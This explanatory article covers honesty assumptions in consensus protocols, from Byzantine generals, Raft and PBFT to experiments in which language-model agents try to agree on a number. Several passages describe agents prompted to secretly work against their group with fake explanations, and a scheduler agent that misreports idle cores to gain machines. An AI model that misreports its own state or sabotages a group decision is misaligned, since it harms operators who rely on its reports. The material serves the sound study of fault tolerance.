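# Honesty assumptions in consensus among AI agents

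## What it means for a participant to be honest

A consensus protocol is a set of rules that lets several participants agree on one value by exchanging messages. Computer scientists have worked on these protocols since the late 1970s, mostly for machines, such as copies of a database that must all install or all discard a transaction, or flight computers that must act on the same sensor reading. More recently, developers have had language-model agents reach agreement this way too. Every consensus protocol rests on an honesty assumption, which is what its designers take for granted about how truthfully and faithfully the participants behave. These assumptions differ a great deal, and the word "honest" obscures some of the differences.

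For example, seven scheduling agents share out computing jobs in a data centre. Each manages one machine, and only that agent can read how many of the machine's processor cores are idle. Before the next batch of jobs arrives, the agents must agree on one figure for spare capacity per machine, which they will all use for planning. Five agents hold the true values 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28. The other two may report anything. If n is the number of participants and f is the number of faulty participants a protocol can tolerate, the group needs a protocol for n = 7 and f = 2.

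An agent's private state is what it knows that others cannot observe directly, including its reading. An agent misreports when it sends a message about its own state, or about messages it has received, that it has reason to know is false.

### Agreement, validity and termination

Consensus has three requirements. Agreement means that no two non-faulty participants decide on different values. Termination means that every non-faulty participant eventually decides. Validity links the decided value to the inputs. Without it the problem would be trivial, since the seven agents could always answer 0 without exchanging any messages.

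Papers define agreement and termination in much the same way, but their definitions of validity differ, and the choice matters for the seven agents. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) requires only that if all participants start with the same value, they decide on that value. The five true values all differ, so the condition never applies, and a unanimous decision for 900 cores would pass. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) has language-model agents try to agree on a number, and requires the result to be one that an honest agent started with, which here means 20, 22, 24, 26 or 28. A looser condition, natural for measurements, accepts anything between the lowest and highest true values, so 25 would also pass, and like the other two conditions it does not pick out a single correct answer.

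Agreement and validity together make up what computer scientists call safety, which means the group never makes a bad decision. Termination is a liveness property, which means the group eventually decides. Suppose the agent holding 20 starts to plan with 22 while the agent holding 28 plans with 26. Safety is broken, and no later message can repair it. If instead the seven are still trading proposals an hour later, safety is intact but liveness is in doubt, though no finite wait can prove it has failed, because they may still decide. The two failures call for different remedies, so Berdoz and colleagues score them separately, recording whether a group reaches a valid consensus, reaches an invalid one, or runs out of rounds.

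### Following the rules, telling the truth, being right

In consensus theory, approving terms such as "honest", "loyal" and "correct" nearly all mean that a participant follows the protocol. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe generals who must agree by messenger on whether to attack, and they call the generals who follow the algorithm "loyal". Dwork and colleagues call a processor "correct" if it performs its instructions correctly and keeps running. In *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), He and Yu write about AI agents that approve changes to computer infrastructure, and they specify that "honest" in the title means compliant with the protocol and does not imply correct judgment.

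Outside that literature, most people would call an agent honest if it reports its private state truthfully. Someone who has to rely on the report may also want it to be correct, meaning that the number of idle cores is what the agent claims. With small changes to the example, an agent can be honest in one of these three senses but not in another.

The agent whose reading is 28 might send 12 to all six others because the team that owns its machine wants to keep the machine free. If it sends that figure on time and in the required form, and passes on the others' figures faithfully, it has followed the protocol even though its report is neither truthful nor correct.

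Now suppose the agent that reads 22 has a monitor that lags by a minute. A large job has just started, so only 9 cores are idle. The agent reports 22 in good faith, so it is truthful. But the figure is wrong, and the agent breaks the rules by sending it to only three of the others.

An agent can send a correct report without reporting what it believes or following the protocol, but this takes some luck. Suppose its slow monitor shows 26 idle cores when only 20 are idle. To avoid work, the agent reports 20, which happens to be correct. It also neglects to relay the messages it was supposed to pass on.

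Other agents can notice a missing or malformed message, at least if they know when to expect one. They cannot tell from the message itself that "12" should have been "28", because a report of 12 looks the same whether the reading behind it is 12 or 28. A protocol that works only on messages can therefore enforce the first sense of honesty far better than the second, and even perfect truthfulness does not guarantee the third. When Lamport and colleagues apply the Byzantine generals problem to real computers, they note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution guarantees only that all processors use the same value. For an important input, they advise using several separate devices, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system.

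Message-passing protocols directly address one kind of lie, equivocation, which means telling different participants different things when the protocol requires one message for all. Suppose each of the seven agents takes the median of the reports it receives, a combining rule that Lamport and colleagues also offer. The two faulty agents tell the agent holding 20 that they have 0 idle cores and tell the agent holding 28 that they have 100.

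- The agent holding 20 sees 0, 0, 20, 22, 24, 26, 28 and decides on 22.
- The agent holding 28 sees 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 100, 100 and decides on 26.

Both applied the same rule correctly and got sensible estimates, but they failed to agree. Algorithms for the Byzantine generals problem have each participant relay what it heard because the loyal participants need the same list before any combining rule can help them agree. If the two faulty agents had told everyone 100, all five would have decided on 26 despite the false reports.

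### Four kinds of participant

Protocol designers usually describe how a participant may fail rather than state which sense of honesty they need. Four such descriptions cover most of the literature.

A participant that crashes stops sending messages, but everything it sent before the crash was correct. For example, an agent holding the value 24 might send it to three others before its machine loses power, and those three still have the correct value. A designer who expects only crash faults therefore treats every message that arrives as reliable and builds in no defence against false ones.

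A Byzantine participant behaves arbitrarily. It may lie, stay silent, equivocate or coordinate with other faulty participants, and it may also behave perfectly for as long as that is useful. It need not be malicious, since a damaged component can produce the same messages as a saboteur. The two unconstrained agents in the example are Byzantine. The designer does not try to predict their behavior and limits only their number. This requires extra participants, and the next section works out how many.

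A rational participant follows the protocol or departs from it, whichever better serves its own preferences. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, introduced such participants into fault tolerance for services that no single owner controls, such as students in a dormitory who store backups on one another's machines. They argue that if every departure from the rules counts as a fault, the protocol needs a limit on faults, and no limit is credible where everyone gains by cheating. Their rational participant has a known utility function and departs from the protocol only for a net gain, so it follows the rules when both options are equally good. The agent that sends 12 instead of 28 fits this definition, provided that someone has correctly written down what its owners want. If the owners want something other than what was written down, such as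 harm to the other teams, Aiyer and colleagues class the agent as Byzantine. They call a participant "altruistic" if it follows the protocol even when it would gain by cheating, which corresponds to what the older theory calls correct.

A participant can also follow every rule in good faith and still judge wrongly, which He and Yu call an epistemic fault. In their example, several AI validators review a request to give a service account write access to a production system. Each one authenticates properly, votes on time and tells everyone the same thing, but together they approve a change that crosses the system's isolation boundary. A scheduling agent would commit the same kind of fault if it counted cores reserved for the nightly backup as idle.

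### What silence tells the others

Whether participants can recognise a crash depends on what they know about timing. A synchronous system has known upper limits on how long a message takes to arrive and on how much faster one participant runs than another. If those limits imply that the agent holding 24 should have answered within two seconds, and it has not, the other six can treat it as faulty. An asynchronous system has no such limits, so the others cannot tell whether the silent agent has lost power or is merely slow.

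Dwork and colleagues define two versions of partially synchronous communication, which lies between the synchronous and asynchronous kinds. In one, a limit on delivery time exists but nobody knows it in advance. In the other, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment, which they call the global stabilization time; this describes a network that loses and delays messages for a while and then recovers. Guessing a limit and counting every late sender as faulty does not help. If the guess is too short, all seven agents soon count as faulty, and a protocol guarantees nothing about the decisions of faulty participants.

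The distinction matters because no deterministic consensus protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous system if even one participant may stop without warning, although every message arrives intact. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved this in 1985 in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*. Dwork and colleagues therefore design protocols that stay safe however late the messages are, but guarantee liveness only once the limit on delivery holds. While messages exceed that limit, seven schedulers running such a protocol may not reach a decision, but they will not commit to different figures.

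An agent that queries a language model over a network has no firm limit on its response time, so partial synchrony probably describes most deployments better than synchrony does. Berdoz and colleagues ran their experiments in synchronous rounds, which is the easier setting.

### When the participant is a language model

The participants in these classical proofs are deterministic machines. Their current state and incoming messages determine their next step, and a designer can in principle check every transition. A language-model agent's behaviour comes from its training and a prompt, and it has no table of transitions to check.

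In the experiments of Berdoz and colleagues, honest and Byzantine agents differ in their prompts. An honest agent is told that it is honest and should work towards a single shared value, while a Byzantine agent is told that it is secretly working against the group and should supply a fake explanation for the others to read. "Honest" therefore describes an agent's instructions, and the experimenters have to find out whether the agent then behaves like a correct processor. Often it does not. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that prompted agents can fail to agree in groups where classical theory guarantees that some algorithm would reach agreement. The experiments by Berdoz and colleagues also barely test the second sense of honesty. The starting numbers were random and no agent had a stake in the outcome, so an honest agent had nothing to gain from misreporting its number,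 whereas schedulers whose owners compete for machines would gain from misreporting.

Language models are also random, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Lamport and colleagues note that majority voting among replicated processors relies on all the non-faulty ones producing the same output from the same input. Two scheduling agents that receive identical lists of seven reports may answer 24 and 26, though neither has crashed or lied. Randomness alone does not prevent consensus. Fischer and colleagues mention termination with probability 1 as a way around their result, and randomised protocols toss coins to achieve it. But designers can prove that these protocols work because they know the odds of the coin, and nobody knows the odds of a model's next answer well enough to build a proof on them.

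*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) argues that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes independent failures, whereas validators from one model family can all fail identically because of a bias in the training data or a weakness in the prompt. The point about model families is sound, but the classical theory does not assume independence. Its theorems hold however much the Byzantine participants collude, as long as no more than f participants are faulty. Independence matters earlier, when an engineer has to argue that f = 2 is a safe choice for seven agents.

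Suppose each of the seven scheduling agents misreads its monitor 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, three or more agents are wrong together in about 0.4% of rounds. If all seven run on one model and make every error in common, the figure is 5%, about thirteen times higher, and all seven are wrong in each of those rounds. Mixing models helps only against errors that come from the model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that reviewers built on different models still fail together when they read the same corrupted data. For example, seven schedulers from different vendors would agree on yesterday's figure if they all used a monitoring service that stopped updating yesterday.

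## Crash faults and Byzantine faults: what each assumption costs

The number of participants needed depends on f and on what the faulty ones may do. On a network with unpredictable delays, five schedulers can tolerate two crashes, but tolerating two liars takes seven. Both figures come from counting how many members two groups of voters must have in common.

### Overlapping majorities

If up to f of the n agents may crash, an agent that asks for votes can count on at most n − f, including its own. A protocol's quorum, the number of matching votes it requires before accepting a decision, can therefore be at most n − f. The f agents that did not answer may have crashed, but they may also be running behind a slow connection and collecting votes for something else. To prevent conflicting decisions, any two quorums must share at least one member, who knows about the earlier vote and can refuse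 to contradict it. Two quorums of size Q share at least 2Q − n members, so with Q = n − f the condition is 2(n − f) − n ≥ 1, which gives n ≥ 2f + 1. For example, seven agents can tolerate three crashes, with quorums of four.

No rule lets six agents tolerate three crashes when message delays are unpredictable. The proof in *Basilic* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) applies to the schedulers as follows. Suppose three agents propose 22 and three propose 26. If the three that proposed 26 have crashed, the others must decide without them, and they must decide 22 because all of them proposed it. If the three that proposed 22 have crashed, the others must likewise decide 26. Now suppose that nobody has crashed, but messages between the two halves are late. Each half sees what it would see if the other had crashed, so one half decides 22 and the other decides 26. A synchronous system avoids this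 disagreement because a missed deadline proves that the silent agents have crashed.

The standard protocols that use this bound are Raft and Leslie Lamport's Paxos. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presented Raft as an alternative to Paxos that is easier to understand. In Raft, each server keeps a copy of a log, which is a numbered list of commands, and the servers must agree on the command at every position. Raft divides time into numbered terms. At the start of a term, one or more servers stand for leader, and each server votes for at most one of them. A candidate with votes from a majority leads for the rest of the term. The leader gives each request a position in the log and sends it to the other servers, its followers. Once a majority has stored the entry, the leader commits it, which makes it final, and tells the followers that they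 may act on it.

If the leader crashes, its successor must not lose a committed entry. A server therefore does not vote for any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. The majority that elects the new leader overlaps with the majority that stored the entry, so at least one voter has the entry and will not vote for a candidate that lacks it.

At each of these steps, the servers trust what the others tell them. Ongaro and Ousterhout claim safety for Raft only under "non-Byzantine conditions", and *From Consensus to Chaos* (2026) describes Raft's setting as one in which nodes are honest but can crash.

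### One liar in the overlap

If the seven agents are numbered from 1 to 7, agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a quorum of four, and so do agents 4, 5, 6 and 7. The two quorums share only agent 4.

With seven agents, Raft can survive three crashes, but one lying agent can defeat it. Suppose agents 1 and 7 stand for leader in the same term. Agent 1 wants to propose 22 and agent 7 wants to propose 26. Agents 2 and 3 vote for agent 1, agents 5 and 6 vote for agent 7, and each candidate votes for itself, so each has three of the four votes it needs. If agent 4 has crashed, nobody wins and the agents hold another election. If agent 4 is honest, it votes for one candidate. But if agent 4 secretly votes for both, the group has two leaders. Agent 4 then confirms to agent 1 that it has stored 22 and to agent 7 that it has stored 26. While messages between the two sides are slow, three honest agents start to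 plan with 22 and the other three with 26.

A lying leader can make agents accept conflicting entries as final without a split vote. In Raft, a follower learns which entries are final from a number in the leader's message and does not count the stored copies itself. The leader can send 22 to three agents and 26 to the other three, for the same position in the log, and tell all six that the entry is final. *T-RBFT* (2026), which proposes a consensus design for blockchains based on trusted hardware, describes this attack and a simpler one in which the leader alters a request before passing it on. A Byzantine server can also try to become leader to overwrite old entries. A candidate states how up to date its log is, and voters compare this claim with their own logs without inspecting the candidate's. If the lying candidate wins, its followers delete any entries that conflict with the ones it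 sends.

Followers can do damage too. In Paxos, for example, a follower could acknowledge a proposal and then discard it, or leave out earlier commands when a new leader asks what it has accepted, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. If that follower is the only member that two quorums share, the new leader never learns of the old decision and may replace it.

These weaknesses matter because crash-tolerant protocols are common. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) lists etcd, CockroachDB and Consul among the systems that use them, and argues that organisations with existing infrastructure may find it impractical to switch. It proposes making the servers accountable instead. In its version of Raft, servers sign key messages, so that after a violation an auditor can collect their records and prove that at least one particular server broke the rules. The

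 audit cannot guarantee to expose more than one, since one is enough to cause the violation. With small messages, the change cut peak throughput to 87.8% of ordinary Raft's and raised latency by 46%, or 44 milliseconds. This overhead is low, but the audit takes place only after the schedulers have committed to different figures.

### Three generals, message by message

A group needs more members to prevent the damage, and Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved how many in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). Lamport wrote in a later note on the paper that people had generally assumed until then that a group of three processors could tolerate one faulty member.

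In the version with generals, which the same three researchers published in 1982, a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who can then tell each other what they heard. Loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that must be the order he sent. The setting is synchronous. Every message arrives, the receiver knows who sent it, and the generals notice when a message is missing. But the messages are "oral", so the sender controls everything in them, and a lieutenant cannot prove what the commander told him.

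One of the three generals may be a traitor. The argument compares what the lieutenants receive in three situations:

| Situation | What lieutenant 1 receives | What lieutenant 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| The commander orders "attack"; lieutenant 2 is the traitor | "Attack" from the commander, "he said retreat" from lieutenant 2 | Irrelevant, since he is the traitor |
| The commander orders "retreat"; lieutenant 1 is the traitor | Irrelevant, since he is the traitor | "Retreat" from the commander, "he said attack" from lieutenant 1 |
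| The commander is the traitor and sends each lieutenant a different order | "Attack" from the commander, "he said retreat" from lieutenant 2 | "Retreat" from the commander, "he said attack" from lieutenant 1 |

If lieutenant 2 is the traitor, lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander ordered it. If the commander is the traitor, lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages and cannot tell the two cases apart, so he still attacks. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever he hears "retreat" from the commander and "he said attack" from lieutenant 1. So when the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

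Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments of this kind, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The rigorous proof by Pease and colleagues also covers conversations of unlimited length, so the lieutenants cannot solve the problem by sending more messages.

The result extends to larger groups. If a protocol let six schedulers reach agreement despite two liars, three generals could run it by each simulating two schedulers. One traitorous general would account for only two lying schedulers, so the protocol would also work for three generals with one traitor, which is impossible. The same argument rules out tolerating f liars in any group of 3f or fewer, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

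Approximate agreement requires as many members as exact agreement. Suppose three generals, one of them a traitor, could always agree on an attack time to within ten minutes. A commander could then send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who ends up with 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who ends up with 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant in between copies the other's decision, or retreats if the other is also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants whose times differ by at most ten minutes can never make opposite decisions, so approximate agreement would give three generals exact agreement, which is impossible with one traitor. A group of schedulers therefore needs as many members to agree on capacity figures to within a core or two as it does to agree on identical ones.

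Four generals can reach agreement even if one is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant repeats it to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three versions he holds. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, the lieutenants are all loyal, so after the exchange they hold the same three orders and reach the same decision by applying the same rule.

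Tolerating f traitors takes f + 1 rounds of relaying, and the number of messages grows fast as f increases. With seven agents, two of them traitors, sharing one agent's reading takes 6 messages in the first round, 30 in the second and 120 in the third. Sharing all seven readings this way takes 1,092 messages. Ordinary code can relay them, so this need not take 1,092 language model calls.

### Quorums of five

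"The Byzantine Generals Problem" shows that tolerating f Byzantine faults requires at least 3f + 1 agents when messages arrive promptly but are unsigned. The same minimum applies when message delays are unpredictable, but for a different reason, and signatures do not remove it in that case.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, argue that an agent must be able to proceed with answers from n − f of the n agents, since f may stay silent. But the silent agents may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the answers that did arrive may come from liars. The honest answers must still outnumber the false ones, so n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

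Counting the overlap between quorums gives the same bound. A liar in the overlap can vote differently in each quorum, so any two quorums must share at least f + 1 members to guarantee that at least one shared member is honest. With quorums of n − f members, this means 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, so n ≥ 3f + 1.

With seven agents, two of them liars, the quorum is five. Any two quorums of five share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 members, and at least one of these is honest. An honest agent votes only once, so if five agents have voted for 22, no five can vote for 26. With six agents, two quorums of four might share only two members, and both could be liars. Raising the quorum to five would put an honest agent in every overlap, but then the two liars could block every decision by not voting.

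A signature proves that agent 4 voted for 22, but agent 4 can also sign a vote for 26. On a slow network, the two sides may not discover the conflict until both have acted.

Castro and Liskov built a protocol on this bound, usually called PBFT, which also agrees on an ordered list of requests. One of the agents, the primary, proposes the order. With seven agents, a request goes through these steps:

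1. The primary gives the request a sequence number and sends its proposal to the six others, the backups.
2. Each backup checks that it has not already accepted a different request under that number from this primary. It then sends a "prepare" message to everyone.
3. An agent that holds the proposal and four matching "prepare" messages from different backups sends a "commit" message to everyone.
4. An agent that holds five matching "commit" messages, possibly including its own, carries out the request once it has carried out all earlier ones.
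5. The client that made the request accepts the result when three agents have reported the same one, since at least one of the three is honest.

In Raft, a follower trusts the leader when it says an entry is final. In PBFT, each agent checks the signed votes itself, so a primary that proposes 22 to some agents and 26 to others cannot get five agents to vote for each. The "prepare" step settles the order under one primary, and the "commit" step preserves a decision when the group replaces a primary that seems to have failed.

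PBFT stays safe however long messages take. To guarantee that clients eventually get an answer, Castro and Liskov assume that delays don't keep growing indefinitely, which is weaker than assuming a fixed deadline. A file system they built on the protocol ran only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one, so the main drawback of Byzantine tolerance there was probably the need for extra machines.

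They also assume that failures are independent, and suggest using different software, administrators and passwords for each machine. As before, independence supports the choice of f, but the overlap argument does not depend on it.

### What removing equivocation buys

The traitorous commander succeeds because he can give two different orders and neither lieutenant can prove it. Lamport and colleagues therefore also consider signed messages, assuming that nobody can forge a signature and everyone can check one. A traitorous lieutenant cannot then invent the report "he said retreat", because he would need the commander's signature. If the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the two exchange what they received, see both signatures and know that he is a traitor. Both now hold the same two orders, so they can reach the same decision by applying any fixed rule,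 such as retreating when in doubt.

If the schedulers sign their messages, the trick from the previous section fails. There, two faulty agents reported 0 idle cores to the agent holding 20 and 100 to the agent holding 28. In the version by Pease and colleagues, an agent that finds two different values signed by the same sender records a blank for that sender. All five honest agents therefore record a blank for both liars, take the median of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, and decide on 24. The two signed values would also convince an outsider that the sender cheated, which is why some systems can punish equivocation by confiscating a deposit.

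With signatures and a known limit on delays, the honest agents all get the same list of reports, no matter how many of the others lie. Lamport's later note nevertheless says that, even with signatures, tolerating f faulty processors requires 2f + 1 in total. This requirement probably reflects what processors do with the list. If four of the seven schedulers lie, the three honest ones still agree on all seven reports, but the liars can set the median to any value they like.

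The deadline is essential because an agent can record a single value with confidence only when it knows no second version is still on its way. On a network with unpredictable delays, signatures therefore do not lower the bound below 3f + 1.

Trusted hardware can reduce the number there too, by preventing the second version from existing. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner change it. It can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of which program is running. *The Ritva Blockchain* (2020) runs Raft inside such an environment, and *Self-Expiring Data Capsule using Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) proposes the same. The machine's owner can still switch it off or hold back its messages, but cannot make the program vote twice or report a false log. The remaining faults are essentially crash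 faults, so 2f + 1 participants are enough again, and seven schedulers with quorums of four could tolerate three hostile owners.

This depends on the hardware resisting attack and on the server's saved vote being current. Ongaro and Ousterhout require a Raft server to save its vote to permanent storage before it answers, so that the vote survives a restart. If the owner controls that storage and restores an older copy, the program may vote again even though it is running correctly, which could again give the group two leaders. The design therefore also has to detect old copies.

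| Faults | Message delays | Signatures | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Known limit | Not needed | f + 1 |
| Crash | Unpredictable | Not needed | 2f + 1 |
| Byzantine | Known limit | No | 3f + 1 |
| Byzantine | Known limit | Yes | Any number to agree on the reports; 2f + 1 for an honest majority among them |
| Byzantine | Unpredictable | With or without | 3f + 1 |
| Byzantine owners, protocol inside trusted hardware | Unpredictable | Attestation by the hardware | 2f + 1 |

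"Unpredictable" here means partially synchronous, so message delays eventually stay within some bound. Without such a bound, Fischer and colleagues' result rules out a guaranteed decision if even one agent can crash.

### Mixed faults

A group may expect some members to crash and others to lie, and treating them all as Byzantine wastes participants. In their protocol Basilic, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli divide faulty participants into Byzantine ones, which may do anything, and two milder kinds. A deceitful participant sends conflicting messages in order to split the group but otherwise follows the protocol. A benign participant never sends conflicting messages, though it may crash or send stale ones. With t Byzantine, d deceitful and b benign participants, the authors prove that consensus is possible exactly when

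n > 3t + d + 2b.

The setting is partially synchronous, with signatures. The formula reduces to n > 3t if all faults are Byzantine and to n > 2b, the crash bound, if all are benign.

With one participant of each kind, the right-hand side is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, so seven agents are enough. They tolerate three faulty members, compared with two under the purely Byzantine bound. The quorum must be five. It has to exceed (n + d + t)/2 = 4.5 so that the two members that may equivocate cannot create two decisions, and it can be at most n − b − t = 5 so that two silent members cannot block the group.

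There are only four honest agents, so if the Byzantine and benign agents stay silent, the honest agents need the deceitful agent's vote to reach the quorum of five. The deceitful agent might keep sending conflicting votes so that no value ever gets five. Basilic solves this by having the agents compare the signed messages they receive. Two conflicting messages from the same sender prove fraud, so the others expel the sender and lower the quorum to four, which the honest agents can reach alone. This is why the formula counts a deceitful participant only once. It counts a Byzantine participant three times because that participant can send conflicting messages and then fall silent, which threatens both safety and liveness.

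Seven agents are enough only if the forecast of fault types is correct. If the agent expected to be deceitful turns out to be fully Byzantine, the requirement becomes n > 3·2 + 2 = 8.

### False inputs that break no rule

A scheduler that reads 28 idle cores but reports 12 to everyone is not deceitful in Basilic's sense, because it sends no conflicting messages. Comparing its signed messages will therefore not expose it.

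No protocol that relies only on messages can do better. Suppose an agent reads 12 idle cores in one run and 28 in another, but enters 12 and follows every rule in both. Its messages depend only on the value it enters and the messages it receives, so it sends the same messages in both runs, or sends them with the same probabilities if the protocol is randomized. The six other agents therefore can't tell the runs apart and reach the same decision, so any rule that rejected the false 12 would also reject the true one.

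Lieutenant 1 was in a similar position when he could not tell which of the other two was the traitor. A fourth general helps him because that general also heard from the commander, but an eighth scheduler would not help here because nobody else has read the monitor. The argument stops applying once other agents have their own evidence, such as a second monitor or a record of how quickly the machine finishes its jobs.

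In the classical definition by Pease and colleagues, the agents must record an honest participant's private value correctly, but for a faulty participant they must only all record the same value. Pease and colleagues state that even with signatures, a faulty participant may lie about its own value.

In many deployments, the agents would be clients of the consensus protocol rather than participants in it. If seven schedulers write their reports to a database that runs PBFT on its servers, only the servers participate in the protocol. PBFT guarantees that honest clients see a consistent record no matter how many other clients are faulty, but Castro and Liskov note that a faulty client can still write garbage to a shared file. They recommend access control, which restricts who may write to the file but does not check what they write.

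A validity condition can still limit the effect of a false input. Byzantine behaviour includes following every rule with a false input, so a designer can count agents that lie in this way towards f. The protocol's guarantees to the honest agents then hold as long as there are no more than f liars in total. How much those guarantees protect the honest agents depends on the kind of validity.

Unanimity, the condition that both Basilic and the protocols of Dwork and colleagues use, constrains the decision only when all honest participants propose the same value. If the five honest schedulers all read 24, two liars cannot change the decision, but if one of the five reads 25, the guarantee no longer applies. Unanimity therefore protects copies of a database well, since they should all compute the same result, but it gives almost no protection to sensors that each measure something different.

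For their language-model agents, Berdoz and colleagues use the condition that an honest participant must have started with the decided value. This would rule out any figure that only liars proposed, but no protocol can guarantee it for the schedulers. Suppose all seven report different numbers, follow the rules and decide on agent 3's figure. If agent 3 had made its figure up, the others would have seen the same messages and decided on a value that no honest agent started with. The same holds for any other agent's figure. They can be sure a value has an honest source only if f + 1 = 3 agents report it. If there are at most three options and all seven agents report, at least three will always report the same one, so the condition suits a choice such as "approve" or "reject" much better than a measurement. For measurements, a designer can instead ask for a result between the lowest and highest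 honest values, which trimming filters aim to produce.

External validity instead requires the decided value to pass a test that does not depend on who proposed it. He and Yu describe this as a condition that every protocol-compliant participant can evaluate with the same result. For machines with 32 cores, the test might be that the figure lies between 0 and 32. It would reject 900 no matter how many agents proposed it, which neither of the other conditions guarantees once there are more than f liars. But it would accept both 12 and 28, because both are possible readings. To catch the agent that reports 12, the test needs evidence from outside the agent, such as a reading signed by the monitor, and the group then depends on the monitor instead of the scheduler.

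## What happens when language-model agents are asked to agree

The bounds in the previous section establish when a working protocol exists, but developers often give language-model agents no protocol. They describe the goal in a prompt, let the agents exchange messages, and leave them to work out how to agree on one answer. Since 2023, several research groups have measured how often this works, mostly on a task like the schedulers', in which each agent starts with a number and all must end with the same one.

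### Averaging, following and refusing to move

In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave each of several GPT-3.5 agents a random number between 0 and 100 and asked the group to converge on one number, without suggesting a method. In each round, every agent saw the others' numbers, wrote down its reasoning and chose a new number. Most groups agreed, usually by moving to the average of the current numbers. Across 2,400 runs with two to eight agents, the final number tended to be close to the average of the starting numbers, and it varied less from run to run in larger groups.

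If three agents hold 20, 22 and 27 and all move to the average, they agree on 23 after one round. Some agents left their own number out of the average. If all three do that, they move to 24.5, 23.5 and 21, and the gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from 7 to 3.5. The gap halves again in each later round, so the agents still converge, but more slowly.

Other habits worked less well. Two agents that each adopted the other's number kept swapping numbers every round. An agent that refused to change its number drew the cooperative agents towards it. A scheduler with 28 idle cores could exploit this by reporting 12 and repeating that figure. When Chen and colleagues prompted several agents in a group of ten to be stubborn, the group could split into clusters that each waited for the other to change its number.

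In one run, an agent wrongly concluded that all the others were about to move to 81. It moved to 81 itself, and the others gradually followed. No agent lied, so this was an epistemic fault, and the group had no way to contain it. A single run shows that such errors can spread, but not how often they do.

Later measurements suggest that averaging is not a general property of language models. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, took eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and measured how each one revises its probability that a statement is true after it hears another agent's probability. If an agent moves from x to x′ on hearing y, the weight it gives the other agent is

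λ = (x′ − x) / (y − x).

Averaging requires λ, the fraction of the distance an agent moves toward the opinion it hears, to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent at 0.6 hears 0.8. If it moves to 0.7, λ is 0.5. If it moves away to 0.5, λ is −0.5, and no weighted average with positive weights can produce that move. Dhayalkar found negative weights and, more generally, agents adopting positions outside the range of the opinions available to them. The gap between the most extreme opinions can then grow, so repeated exchanges no longer guarantee agreement.

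Small biases also add up. If each exchange raises the group's average probability by 0.01, a group that starts at 0.3 approaches certainty after about 70 exchanges, whether or not the statement is true. Dhayalkar simulated populations of 10,000 agents with the update rules he measured, and for four of the eight models the population became confident in false claims. This does not overturn the result of Chen and colleagues, because agents may treat beliefs about facts differently from arbitrary numbers. But a designer who relies on agents averaging their beliefs should check that the chosen model does so.

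### A game with a vote to stop

Berdoz and colleagues set their agents a stricter task. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group must settle on a number that one of the honest agents started with. An average therefore usually fails: 23 would be invalid for agents that started with 20, 22 and 27. Each round has three steps:

1. Every agent reads a summary of the previous round, with the others' numbers, shortened versions of their explanations, and its own private notes.
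2. It sends everyone a number and a public explanation.
3. Having seen the new proposals, it votes to stop or to continue.

The game ends when at least two thirds of all agents, including any Byzantine ones, vote to stop. If that has not happened after 50 rounds, the run counts as no consensus.

Byzantine agents may propose any number, give any explanation and adapt to what the others do. But they must send the same message to everyone, which rules out equivocation, the attack that leads to the 3f + 1 bound for unsigned messages. They also cannot impersonate other agents or block messages. All messages arrive on time, so the impossibility result of Fischer and colleagues does not apply.

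Without Byzantine agents, a simple rule solves the problem. Each agent proposes its starting number, then switches to the lowest number it saw. In the second round, all the agents hold the same valid number and can vote to stop.

The agents did much worse than this rule. Across 600 runs without any Byzantine agents, only 41.6% ended in valid consensus. (Berdoz and colleagues also say they ran each of the 12 configurations they describe 25 times, which would make 300 runs, so the results may rest on fewer than 600.) Groups running Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version. For both models, many failures were timeouts.

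Larger groups reached valid consensus less often, 46.6% of the time with four agents and 33.3% with sixteen. Some decline is to be expected because every honest agent must hold the same number when the game stops. If each agent independently strayed from the common number in 5% of rounds, four agents would all match in 81% of rounds and sixteen in 44%.

### The cost of a warning

Berdoz and colleagues also compared two prompts in these runs, one of which warned that the network might contain Byzantine agents. Every agent was honest under both prompts. With the warning, Qwen3-14B groups reached valid consensus in 59.1% of runs. Without it, they succeeded in 75.4% and took about half as long.

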